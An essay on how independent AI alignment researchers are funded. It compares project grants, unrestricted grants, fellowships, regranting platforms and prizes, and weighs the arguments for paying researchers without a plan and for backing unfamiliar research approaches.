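# Funding independent alignment research without grant proposals: fellowships, unrestricted grants and the case for unconventional ideas

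## How independent alignment researchers are paid

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects or loss of human control. This is roughly the definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute. Much of this work happens at AI companies, universities and research nonprofits, but some is done by independent researchers, who set their own research agendas and aren't employed by any such organisation.

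Researchers may work independently because their topic is too far from what machine-learning departments publish or what a company needs for its next model, or because they lack the usual credentials. In *Funding for alignment research* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered money in similar cases, where the topic was outside the typical research paradigms of machine learning or the researcher had an unusual background.

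Donors usually cover independent alignment researchers' living costs. People in the field disagree about how donors should do this. Some would pick promising people and pay them without asking for a plan. Others care more about funding approaches nobody else is trying. Still others would send the money through organisations and mentors and expect stated outputs at the end.

### The arrangements

Two researchers can each receive $50,000 on very different terms. The most important differences are how much the recipient must specify in advance and how long the money lasts.

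| Arrangement | What it is | What the recipient specifies in advance | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | Money for work that a proposal describes | The work, usually with a budget, often with milestones | The life of the project |
| Unrestricted grant | Money for a person or body free to decide what to work on | Nothing about the research | Until it runs out |
| Stipend fellowship | A living allowance; the recipient chooses the research | At most a broad field | A fixed term |
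| Mentored fellowship | A paid programme with a supervisor | Usually an output by the end | A fixed term, usually months |
| Upskilling grant | A small grant to learn a field before producing research in it | What to learn | Usually months |
| Employment | A salary from a university, company or research organisation | Little on paper, but the employer has a large say in the agenda | Open-ended, while the employer has money |

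The table leaves out regranting because it changes who decides but doesn't set the terms. A donor gives a budget to a regrantor, who decides how to hand it out, and the money can take almost any of the forms above. The grants tend to be small. *Where regrantors give*, a public record from Manifund, a website that runs a regranting programme, lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors. They total $5.1m, an average of about $15,000 each.

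An employee may have steady pay for years without ever writing a grant proposal, because the employer has already arranged funding with the donor. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36m grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. A researcher there has more security than a small individual grant can provide, but gives up some say over what to work on. An independent researcher is free to choose a topic, but may run out of money before the work produces results.

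The field has little funding that both requires nothing in advance and lasts for years, so the argument over unconditional funding is partly hypothetical. Advocates are usually asking for something donors have rarely tried, while critics are often judging short grants that required a light plan.

### One researcher's offer, then a standing fund

Christiano's offer is a useful early case because he wrote down the terms. He planned to allocate about $120,000 in 2017, at $10,000 a month for one to twelve months of full-time work, which was enough to fund one person for a year. An application had to be shorter than a page and could be a single paragraph. It covered the research or the "directions you would like to consider", any evidence that the applicant could do good research, and practical matters such as timing and current employment. Blog posts and thoughtful comments counted as evidence,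 as did papers.

Christiano said openly that he answered to nobody for his decisions, that he expected to fund areas he already understood, and that he thought many people would do better to pursue a conventional career. The early grants were also small, with $20,000 going to one person and $10,000 each to two others.

Under this offer, applicants named a direction, and Christiano would pay for whatever they got done, since in his experience detailed oversight and roadmaps often don't help open-ended research. A researcher who wanted more money afterwards could ask him what he would, in hindsight, have been willing to pay for the finished work, and then sell him up to half the credit for it at that valuation. In his example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months. If he values her output at $300,000 and she sells 30% of the credit, she gets $90,000 for the next stretch. If he values it at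 $100,000, she can raise at most $50,000, less than she had the first time, and she may well not bother.

Christiano has since stopped making grants. By then the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a larger funder, was already doing something similar. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking operation within effective altruism, the movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Between 2017 and 2026 the LTFF made over 820 grants worth just under $35m in total. The average grant was about $43,000, which would cover a little over four months at Christiano's monthly rate.

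EA Funds became one of the first grantmakers to routinely make small grants to individuals. Its *December 2021* report lists a $50,000 grant to John Wentworth among its exciting grants. The one-line description says the money is for his AI alignment research and doesn't name a project. Grants like this fall somewhere between a project grant and an unrestricted one. Wentworth applied for the money, so he presumably had some sort of plan, but the fund seems to have been backing him more than a particular project.

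The LTFF ran fixed application rounds for its first few years, three a year around 2020. It then moved to rolling applications. The number of applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and the number of grants rose from 34, worth about $1.3m, to 263, worth about $9.1m. The acceptance rate in the later period was 30%, which is high for research funding.

The staffing did not grow to match. Most of the managers had other jobs and gave the fund perhaps three to ten hours a week. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median applicant waited a respectable 29 days for an answer, but a few waited far longer, which raised the fund's all-time average to 54 days. A month's delay is an annoyance to a university with a payroll, but it can determine whether an individual leaves a job to do independent research, or continues that research when their last grant is running out.

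### Why the fund closed

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund. Its head, Parikh, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), but was not speaking for every manager.

When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety. Now several funders run high-volume programmes covering technical research, policy and career changes. The managers also wanted to do other things, including trying new ways of giving money away. The grants Parikh was most excited about, including those to individuals, often caused the fund's parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, legal trouble out of proportion to their size.

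His most interesting reason is that full-time grantmakers spend too little time near actual research or the building of organisations. Without years of prior experience, he thinks, they rarely know an area well enough to back an idea that others overlook or look down on. The LTFF had relied instead on people who did the work themselves and made grants on the side. But this arrangement left applicants waiting, and it depends on busy people continuing to find the time. The fund never really found a way to have managers who were both close to the research and free to process grants promptly.

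Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where individuals with early-stage projects could apply at any time without an introduction, and gave part of the remaining money to a new fund for that purpose. This seems to weaken the argument that other funders now fill the gap, since there would have been less need for the new fund if they did. A career-transition grant also doesn't replace funding for a few months of free research time, even if the amounts are the same.

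About $0.9m of the balance seeded the new fund. The old managers kept control of the other three-quarters, about $2.8m, for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. They also retired the LTFF name. Parikh thought the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a different team had not yet earned it.

### The successors

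Lowe Lundin, who runs the new Transformative AI Fund, announced it on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* entry. It started with a seed grant of about $1m and has full-time staff, which the LTFF mostly lacked. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, and individuals, new organisations and existing organisations starting something new can apply at any time.

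On paper, that covers everyone the LTFF used to serve, but the emphasis has moved. EA Funds argues that the field has built plenty of fellowships and courses to develop people but has done much less to start the organisations that employ them. It considers small early grants important because organisations begin with them. Independent researchers who want to spend two years alone on a hard problem are still eligible, but the fund's case to donors better describes those who hope to found an organisation.

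The $1m in seed money is enough for six grants at the top of the usual range or a hundred at the bottom. The LTFF gave away nine times that amount in its busiest year. Lundin's team is raising more and is now taking applications. At launch, it promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026. Until it publishes them, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money goes to individual researchers.

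Lightcone Commons is much larger. Its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong, the forum where much independent alignment work first appears. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a design known as the S-process, in which evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, donors choose how far to follow each evaluator, and software divides the cost among the donors. Habryka, who is Lightcone's chief executive, had already helped build such software for two earlier programmes, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which together used it to distribute over $100m.

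He expected donors to give out $15m to $25m in the first round, with another round about every three months. The largest pledge was $10m from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on condition that other donors matched it. The LTFF pledged about $2m. Donors pay an extra 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators whose advice they took and 3% to the platform. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. This may be the most important rule for unfamiliar research, because a strange proposal can be funded if one person with a budget likes it, without a committee's approval.

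A commenter under the launch post calculated that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer, and complained that this was slower than other major grantmakers. The reply was that waits should average around two months after the first round, with monthly rounds possible from early 2027. Donors can also fund projects faster by giving an invited "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately, without anyone's approval. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and it does well in the next round, the first $10,000 of its award goes back into the grantor's budget, so the grantor loses money only on projects that the later evaluators turn down. Habryka wants most successful applicants eventually to receive at least part of their money within a week or two of applying, but limited such grants in the first round.

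By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had settled the grants from its first round and published a report on them. The platform is also starting to take applications for other funders. Applications to the Epistemics Fund, a separate programme, are now made there and also enter the standard round, as Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* form explains. This is mostly good for applicants, since one application reaches many donors. But more of the field's small grants now run through one website and a list of evaluators that Habryka largely selects, although donors may bring their own evaluators.

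### A formal competition

The Alignment Project is an example of conventional grant funding. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15m from governments, companies and philanthropies, and later additions brought the total to £27m. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

Selection had two stages. Assessors first scored every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and 101 applicants advanced. They then worked with AISI staff on an execution plan, a budget and a theory of change, meaning how the research would make a difference. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

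About one in thirteen applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded, compared with nearly one in three at the LTFF in its busiest year. But the project's grants were larger, ranging from £50,000 to £1m according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, and £27m across 60 projects is an average of £450,000. That pays for a research group, whereas an LTFF grant paid for part of a year of one person's time. Winners could also get cloud computing and regular access to AISI's own researchers, which someone working alone would struggle to buy.

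Formal competitions can also reward unfamiliar work. Two of the three projects that UK AISI chose to present are unusual for alignment research. One, by economists at Yale and MIT, is about designing rules and incentives around AI systems, and the other, by Stanford researchers, is about a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. But these researchers are established academics, and the third project belongs to a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists in AI. The Alignment Project brought unfamiliar ideas into the field through highly credentialed people, which does little to help the outsider whom Christiano had in mind.

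Researchers also can't plan around this funding. When UK AISI announced the 60 winners, it said a second round would open in the summer. It has since closed applications and thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run further academic grants.

### What funders ask for now

Nearly every funder that is open to anyone still requires an application. The main change since 2017 has been in the length of applications, and few funders ask for less than the single paragraph Christiano requested.

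Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page says that applying "takes a few minutes". The form has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants may structure the first three answers however they like and can keep editing the application after they submit it. The estimate presumably covers filling in the form, not working out a persuasive case. The predecessor programme asked for more time. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* suggested that one to two hours should be enough, and announced weekly co-working sessions to stop applicants agonising over the form.

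The Transformative AI Fund also requires an application and accepts one at any time. Other funders open and close:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, runs large annual rounds. It recommended $34.33m of grants in 2025, well over its own estimate of $10m to $20m, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For 2026 the range was $20m to $40m, with applications due by 22 April, as one of the evaluators told readers (Shapira, in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*).
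- grantmaking.ai, a public database where anyone can review projects, ran a $1m round in the summer of 2026 with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* gave 13 July as the priority deadline.
- The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that backs speculative technology, took proposals until 31 October 2026 for grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call asks for concrete milestones within one to three years and strongly favours people who will work in person from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Review takes about three months.

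Even a small grant can come with many requirements. Foresight's criteria, for example, include high risk and high reward, but also feasibility and deliverables. Many funders ask for both, so an applicant with a very uncertain idea has to decide how much more certain to sound than they are.

Larger grants do not always require longer applications. Astralis Foundation offered most grantees between $100,000 and $2m under *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for policy work rather than alignment research. It expected the first application to take under an hour for applicants who already had a project in mind. A short form does little for a researcher who wants to spend a year thinking about a problem before settling on a project.

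Few funders offer money with no proposal at all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an Initiative Committee of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, which makes grants without receiving or requiring applications. This is the fund's own description, as reproduced on the listings site Granted AI. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can also recommend somebody who never applied. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has a private fund that makes grants at its managers' discretion, but its *Frontier AI Fund* page mentions 18 grantees from the first nine months, all of them organisations.

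Prizes for finished work require no proposal. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that does not resist being corrected or shut down. Harms gave out $27,000 in July and another $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in all (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026). The largest new award he highlighted was $14,000, to Rubi Hudson for a method of constructing goals that accept updates. He deliberately passed over well-known researchers to reward people who were not yet established, and he hoped to give out more than $60,000 in December. Recipients could spend the money as they liked, and nobody had to predict whether the research would work. But they had to do the research first, using other people's money or their own savings, and $14,000 covers six weeks at Christiano's old rate of pay.

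Committees, evaluators and prizegivers can all pay a researcher who has written no plan, but only if they have already heard of that researcher. Someone who has no published work and knows none of the funders cannot ask for this money, and still has to fill in an application that asks what they would do with the grant.

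## The case for paying researchers without asking for a plan

Some donors would rather choose a person and ask for no research plan. In *Alignment Fellowship*, a LessWrong post, a prospective donor was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit. The idea was inspired by the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects instead of going to college. Recipients would be people who wanted to work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) but spent much of their time on something else because they needed the money.

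The donor asked readers how much to pay, and mentioned the Thiel Fellowship's $200,000 over two years as a possible figure. Several replies favoured giving less money to more people. One commenter thought $75,000 a year would bring most of the benefit, and also saw value in a safety net of $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years. Another would show candidates the whole budget and ask how much of it they needed to work unimpeded. Three fellowships at the Thiel rate would cost $600,000. The same money would support four people for two years at $75,000 a year, or give eight to ten people the safety net. The donor also suggested letting members of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, vote on the recipients. Commenters liked this much less than the basic idea.

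Most of the donor's case is a quotation from *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI full-time and has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. His argument, combined with those of other supporters, is roughly that applying for money takes time away from research, and that the need to look fundable changes what people choose to research. On this view, nobody can describe a new approach before finding it, so donors should judge the person instead, which is often easier, and people who feel trusted and don't worry about money do better work.

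Mowshowitz recommends these grants to donors who already know someone they trust to use the freedom well, a condition the quotation leaves out. The fellowship, however, could fund people the donor has never met.

### The time spent applying

Mowshowitz writes that "the process of applying for grants, raising money, and justifying your existence sucks." Some evidence from universities suggests that it also takes a lot of time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which faculty at top American universities spent 8% of their total time, and 19% of their research time, preparing grant proposals.

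Applying for grants is harder for newcomers. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* describes small organisations that must learn each funder's rules, repeat the same compliance checks for several funders, and compete in calls that look open but favour incumbents. They can rarely reuse a rejected proposal, though Lightcone Commons has made this easier for independent alignment researchers.

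UK AISI's Alignment Project made 60 awards from over 800 applications. If 800 applicants had each spent five working days on a proposal, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would have been 4,000 days, or about 18 years of one person's work. Unsuccessful applicants would have spent 3,700 of those days. If each proposal had taken one day, the total would have been 800 days.

Five days may be too high an estimate. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the first form allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and a timeline, and 200 on the budget, along with a list of previous work. Only shortlisted applicants wrote a full proposal, and they had four weeks and an assigned adviser to help them develop it. If every applicant spent one day on the first form and the 101 shortlisted applicants spent ten more on the full proposal, the total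 would fall to about 1,800 days.

Even 4,000 days spent on proposals is modest compared with the money awarded. It comes to 67 days per award, worth about £27,000 at £400 a day, or 6% of the average grant. Saving that time would be useful, but it doesn't justify giving up on proposals.

The problem is much worse for someone living on short grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's busiest year, 30% of applications succeeded, and its average grant would have paid for about 90 working days at Christiano's old rate. At that success rate, a researcher spends on average almost 17 days applying for each 90 days of funding if an application takes five days, or a little over three if it takes one. A shorter application or a longer grant would help a lot, and the donor could still ask what the money is for.

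### Why a shorter form may not help

Gross, a statistician, and Bergstrom, a biologist, give a reason to worry about wasted effort even when the form is short. They use the economic theory of contests, in which people spend effort to win a prize and most of that effort has no other use. The 800-applicant example treats the time per application as fixed, but in their model applicants choose how much time to spend, and they spend more when the competition is stiffer.

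Each researcher has an idea worth *v*, measured in the scientific progress it would produce. The funder cannot see *v* and gives money to the strongest proposals. A researcher decides how strong to make the proposal, *x*, by maximising

(*v*₀ + *v*) · η(*x*) − (1 − *k*) · *c*(*v*, *x*)

Here η(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, and *v*₀ is any private reward for winning, such as a promotion. The term *c*(*v*, *x*) is the research that the applicant gives up to write the proposal. This loss rises with the strength of the proposal and falls with the quality of the idea, because good ideas are easier to write up convincingly. The applicant recovers a share *k* of the loss because writing the proposal improves the idea. Gross and Bergstrom set *k* at one third in their main example, so they assume that writing a proposal does help applicants think.

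Suppose that reviewers rank proposals perfectly and that winning brings no private reward. Everyone whose idea is above some cut-off wins, and everyone below it stays out, knowing they would lose. The winners still have to make their proposals strong enough that the person at the cut-off would gain nothing by matching them. Otherwise, somebody just below the cut-off could write a slightly better proposal and take the money. For the person at the cut-off, the wasted effort equals the entire value of winning. Researchers with better ideas can write an equally strong proposal with less effort, and science gains only this difference.

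When there are many awards, the gain is large because the cut-off is low and the best ideas are far above it. The gain shrinks as awards become scarce, until even the best ideas are only slightly above the cut-off and the effort of applying uses up almost all their value. The table shows this perfect-review case with Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative numbers, in which the best possible idea is worth 1, the worst is worth 0.25, and weak ideas are the most common.

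| Share of researchers who can win | Average value of a winning idea | Average effort wasted per winner | Gain to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The third row matches the Alignment Project's success rate. As the funder becomes more selective, it supports better ideas, but the waste grows faster than the quality. In its account of the research, University of Washington (2019) describes grant competitions as contests over who writes the best applications instead of who has the best ideas. In the model, the best ideas do get the money, but the the problem is how much research their owners give up to prove that their ideas are the best.

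Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers without data, so the table is not an estimate of real waste. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces waste, because applicants have less reason to spend another week polishing if a panel can't tell an excellent proposal from a very good one. Private rewards increase waste, because they make everyone work harder without changing who wins. When there are few awards, private rewards can cause a competition to destroy more science than it funds. Independent researchers presumably feel this pressure strongly, since their private reward includes being able to pay the rent.

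In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a funder can't save researchers much time by changing the application form, because the size and number of the prizes determine how hard people compete. They give two real examples, which they call anecdotes. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of an application in 2014, and researchers then spent more time applying, both individually and in total. Two divisions of America's National Science Foundation replaced two single-stage competitions a year with one two-stage competition, partly to reduce the workload. The workload hardly fell, and the divisions later abandoned the change.

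Still, if the assumption of five days is roughly right, applicants to the Alignment Project wasted far less than 85% of the value of the awards. The model describes long-running competitions in which applicants have learned how much effort it takes to win, but this was a first round. Applicants can also reuse material or send one proposal to several funders, which reduces the work each application takes.

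Unconditional grants don't automatically avoid the contest either. If a donor advertised $200,000 with no strings attached, many people would work hard to look promising. One commenter said the fellowship's vote would replace applications with promotion. The saving in effort is much clearer when the donor approaches someone who hasn't asked for money. Gross and Bergstrom suggest letting grantmakers scout in this way, rewarding finished work, or using partial lotteries. They warn that scouting and rewards can favour people who have already succeeded and raise new barriers for groups that funders have tended to overlook.

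### Looking fundable

Mowshowitz seems to care less about the lost hours than about how the need for money affects the research. Researchers who will soon have to justify themselves have a reason to prefer legible work, which outsiders can easily understand and assess. He calls this "a severe warping effect" and thinks a version of it is doing huge damage to academic science. The need for money also discourages ambition, because it is hard to start a three-year project when the next application is due in six months.

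The Alignment Project's rules encourage researchers to do legible work. Assessors looked for clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and for tangible outputs with a route to practical use. UK AISI normally pays winners monthly in arrears, after they have reported on milestones. Applicants also had to name a university, nonprofit or company, so a person working alone would have needed to find or create one. These rules are reasonable for a government body spending public money, but a researcher who vaguely suspects that everyone is thinking about a problem in the wrong way would struggle to fill in the deliverables section without making something up.

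Mowshowitz thinks the best projects that are easy to explain probably have funding already, so other funders may have considered and rejected one that is still looking for money. A donor who understands work that others can't assess has a better chance of making a difference by funding it, and may be the only person in a position to do so.

Anonymous donors pay Mowshowitz, essentially unconditionally, to write and to pursue whatever he thinks best. They share their opinions but don't try to influence his decisions, and he feels no pressure to make his work legible to keep the money. His example is encouraging, but it is one satisfied recipient's account of his own funding. His donors can also read much of his work soon after he writes it. A researcher working on the foundations of alignment might have nothing to show for a year, so funding them on the same terms would take much more trust.

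Much illegible work is hard to understand because it is confused, which makes such work harder to defend. A funder who can't follow a proposal can't tell whether it is deep or muddled, and sometimes the person who wrote it can't either. Alignment has few agreed tests that would expose a bad idea, so a researcher could pursue a bad idea for years without anything going obviously wrong. Having to convince a sceptical outsider is one of the few checks available. Other researchers will also have to understand the work before they can use it.

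Supporters can reasonably reply that researchers should explain their work later, when there is something to explain. But two years is short. A fellow who needs money for a third year will have to persuade someone, and will probably start thinking about how the work looks well before the second year ends. A longer grant would postpone this pressure. A promise of further support would help more, but the donor would have to decide what the promise depends on.

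### Plans for ideas that don't exist yet

Project grants suit researchers who already know what they are going to do. Someone looking for a new approach to alignment can't list deliverables and a timeline until they have found most of it. A donor who insists on a detailed plan will therefore lose some of the applicants they most want. Other applicants will propose a more predictable project, or invent a plan and ignore it once they have the money.

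This argument shows a limit of the contest model. Gross and Bergstrom assume that applicants already have ideas and know how good they are, so the funder can learn something useful from a proposal that takes a lot of work to write. If the applicant doesn't have the idea yet, the proposal can at best show how well they think, which a donor could learn from something they have already written.

Even without knowing the answer, most people doing exploratory research can say what bothers them about current approaches, what they would read or try first, and what would make them give up. Christiano asked for little more than this in 2017, and a paragraph was enough. A donor can learn a lot from such a paragraph, including whether the applicant has noticed the obvious difficulties. Asking for one also lets the donor find out, before granting $200,000, if an applicant can't write it.

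So the fact that researchers can't specify a discovery in advance is a strong argument against milestones, but a very weak one against asking for a short plan. A funder can also ask for a plan and let the recipient drop it. Researchers would still spend an afternoon writing down their best guess, but they wouldn't have to defend a bad guess for two years. An unconditional grant seems to me to have little advantage over this, unless recipients feel bound by a plan even after the funder tells them they aren't.

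### Judging a person

Tyler Cowen, the economist who runs the Emergent Ventures grant programme, describes his approach to philanthropy as "person first". He treats a grant mainly as an investment in the recipient, because he thinks their view of what is important will often be better than his.

Other supporters of giving to people rather than to projects or organisations expect somebody who is good at solving problems to be good at choosing them too. They also think a donor can assess a person by looking at their past work and talking to them, perhaps in less than an hour. They consider an organisation harder to assess because it combines people of varying ability, has overheads, and often has no customers or measurable results that would show whether it is failing. Staff at a large organisation also tend to share its assumptions, so several individuals with different views may be more likely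 to come up with something new.

Some donors have tried this with their friends. One gave unsolicited gifts of several thousand dollars to friends who were short of money while doing work the donor considered important. Some declined, but a strong majority of those who accepted later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations, after years of making their projects easier to explain. The donor advises others to make gifts instead of loans, to keep quiet about them, and not to give this way if they are bad judges of character or ability.

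That is a good record for small sums, but the donor knew these people well, and there was no comparison with similar friends who got nothing. Later grants show that other funders came to like the projects, which isn't quite the same as the projects being good. If the worry about legibility is right, funders' approval is not a very reassuring measure of quality.

Critics think that most donors would do badly at this. In their view, someone who gives away less than $200,000 a year and spends under five hours a week on it can find a decent organisation fairly easily, but picking exceptional individuals is difficult and error-prone. *Most donors get risk wrong* similarly suggests, as a starting point, that donors put 70% of their giving into low-risk, evidence-backed work and 20% to 30% into funds that make enough risky grants to survive many failures, leaving at most 10% for direct bets. Someone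 giving $100,000 a year would then have up to $10,000 for individuals, which is half the cost of the cheapest version of the safety net for one person.

Both sides can be right, because they have different donors in mind. A programmer who has spent ten years arguing with alignment researchers may know which of their friends does careful work. A wealthy stranger has to rely on reputation, which has many of the same problems as a polished proposal. When a commenter suggested that the prospective donor behind *Alignment Fellowship* collect nominations and make the final choice personally, the donor replied that they "most certainly can't", beyond a "vibe-check". The donor would need someone else to judge the candidates, and so couldn't claim that judging people was the easy part.

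Giving money to people one knows can also strain those relationships. Mowshowitz says that Jaan Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he wouldn't have to wonder whether people talking to him were after money. This risk was small with the friends who received a few thousand dollars, since they hadn't asked for money and didn't expect more. It would be greater for someone who gave out two-year salaries, because word of that would spread faster.

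### Trust and money worries

A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship* who had made several such grants thought that the feeling that "someone believes in me" motivates people much more than funding stress does. The commenter's example was a $12,000 upskilling grant to a mathematician who went on to find glitch tokens, pieces of text that make language models behave oddly. The commenter had found the mathematician and arranged the grant without waiting for an application.

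Supporters disagree about how much researchers need to be paid to stop worrying about money. Mowshowitz would pay enough that recipients don't have to think about reasonable expenses. The commenter thought that access to $20,000 to $25,000 a year would already greatly reduce many people's worries. A donor could guarantee that amount and pay only those who turned out to need it, which might make it cheaper than it looks. The commenter also saw the low pay as a useful filter. It would probably select for commitment, but also for people who have no children or debts and can live somewhere cheap.

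More security might also make some people work less. Deadlines help people finish things, and a researcher who is stuck can drift for a long time when nobody expects anything. Donors may not notice this, because they hear much more from recipients who did well than from those who quietly gave up. Experiments with longer and less conditional grants are better evidence than donors' own experience.

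A fixed term also mostly postpones the worry about money. Someone who leaves a job for a two-year fellowship can relax for the first year, but by the middle of the second they need another grant or another job. If the research went nowhere, they may have less to show an employer than before they started. This risk is greatest for the people the fellowship is meant to attract, who are now doing other work for financial reasons.

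Mowshowitz proposes combining unconditional grants with retrospective funding. He wants people who make big contributions to be able to expect a reward, and he thinks donors should give those who have earned their trust more freedom, without asking them to prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. This could give researchers security well beyond any fixed term but, like the corrigibility prizes, it only helps people who have already found a way to do the research.

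## The case for funding unfamiliar approaches

The case for funding unfamiliar research is separate from the case for dropping the requirement for a research plan, although many people believe both. UK AISI still demanded a detailed proposal when it funded unfamiliar work by economists on incentives around AI systems. Christiano came close to funding familiar work with no conditions in 2017, when he asked for only a paragraph but expected to fund areas he already understood.

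An unfamiliar approach is one that few people work on and most alignment researchers would not have picked. Supporters think such approaches deserve funding because nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, because the first person on an ignored topic may contribute more than another person on a crowded one, and because long shots make sense if ordinary work will probably fail. These arguments depend on different facts, so a donor can accept one and reject the others.

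### Ideas that are wrong in a useful way

Researchers often describe alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that they don't yet agree on its basic problems, concepts or standards of success. In a mature field, a funder can turn down a proposal because it contradicts established knowledge, but alignment has much less established knowledge to judge proposals against.

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a 2022 essay from the alignment start-up Conjecture, argues that current alignment proposals are worth working on even though none is worth betting on. Its reasoning is that science advances mostly through partly wrong ideas that other people then correct. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than the system it replaced. The title alludes to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes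 "mostly in the right direction" and found it quite difficult to imitate.

The essay goes through several alignment agendas in this spirit. One is Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, roughly the idea that different minds will tend to divide the world into the same concepts. The essay leaves open whether the idea is true, or whether it would help anyone read the concepts inside an AI, but argues that it gives researchers a better way to think about why human values are so easy to specify badly. If progress happens this way, a funder should want researchers who differ from one another, because even excellent researchers would soon run out of new things to notice if they all thought alike.

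One commenter replied that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage at first were garbage, and asked whether the great ideas had any recognisable quality at the time. The essay's closest answer is its praise for the researchers it discusses, who understand the standard arguments about why alignment is hard. That is a sensible filter, but it favours people who already know the field and may exclude an outsider with a new idea.

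The historical examples also had to meet an easier standard than alignment research does. Another commenter pointed out that a historian can count any important discovery as a success, while alignment researchers have to solve this particular problem. For example, the essay credits the debate over the foundations of mathematics with giving rise to computer science, but the people who wanted a complete and provably consistent foundation for mathematics never got one.

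Those scientists had no deadline either. The essay assumed that researchers had 5 to 15 years from 2022, or until 2027 to 2037, and proposed finding ways to speed up science. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, now thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). On either timeline, a flawed idea that needs twenty years of correction would be ready too late.

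Failed research can still be useful if it shows that a problem is harder than people hoped. Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, made this point in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving accepted that all the Alignment Project's bets might fail, but good evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would still help governments decide how much time they need and which systems to allow. Similarly, once mathematicians proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, people could stop looking for one.

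Researchers only provide this benefit if they explain why they failed. Someone who spends a year on an odd idea and then changes subject without explaining why leaves the next person to repeat the mistake. Funders of unfamiliar work therefore have good reason to ask for a final write-up, even if they didn't require a plan.

### The first researcher and the hundredth

Irving estimated that only a few thousand person-years had gone into alignment, mostly into a handful of approaches. He thought a new angle was more likely to transform a field at this stage than a mature field. Cryptographers, for instance, built secure communication between strangers on a few ideas about operations that are easy to perform but hard to reverse.

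The argument from neglect relies on diminishing returns. Suppose the second person to work on an approach adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much, and the hundredth adds a hundredth as much. A donor choosing between the hundredth researcher on a popular approach and the first on an ignored one should then pick the ignored one if it is more than 1% as promising. If each person's contribution instead falls with the square root of the number of people, the ignored approach has to be more than 10% as promising.

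The first researcher on a topic may also do worse than this suggests. A popular approach already has software, colleagues and reviewers who can spot errors quickly, while someone starting alone has to create these or work without them. The second or third person on a topic may therefore be more productive than the first.

AE Studio, a software company, focuses its alignment research on neglected ideas. It originally used its consulting profits to fund research on brain-computer interfaces, and later applied the same model to alignment. Researchers come up with the ideas, and the company supplies engineers, managers and computing power to test them quickly. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a survey of alignment agendas, puts the programme at about 15 full-time staff.

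One of AE Studio's ideas is self-other overlap, which makes a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike, by analogy with human empathy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, called it "not obviously stupid on a very quick skim", which the company's *AE and AI Alignment* quotes as praise. AE Studio also looks for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make an AI system both safer and more capable. AI companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods and would be less likely to remove them later.

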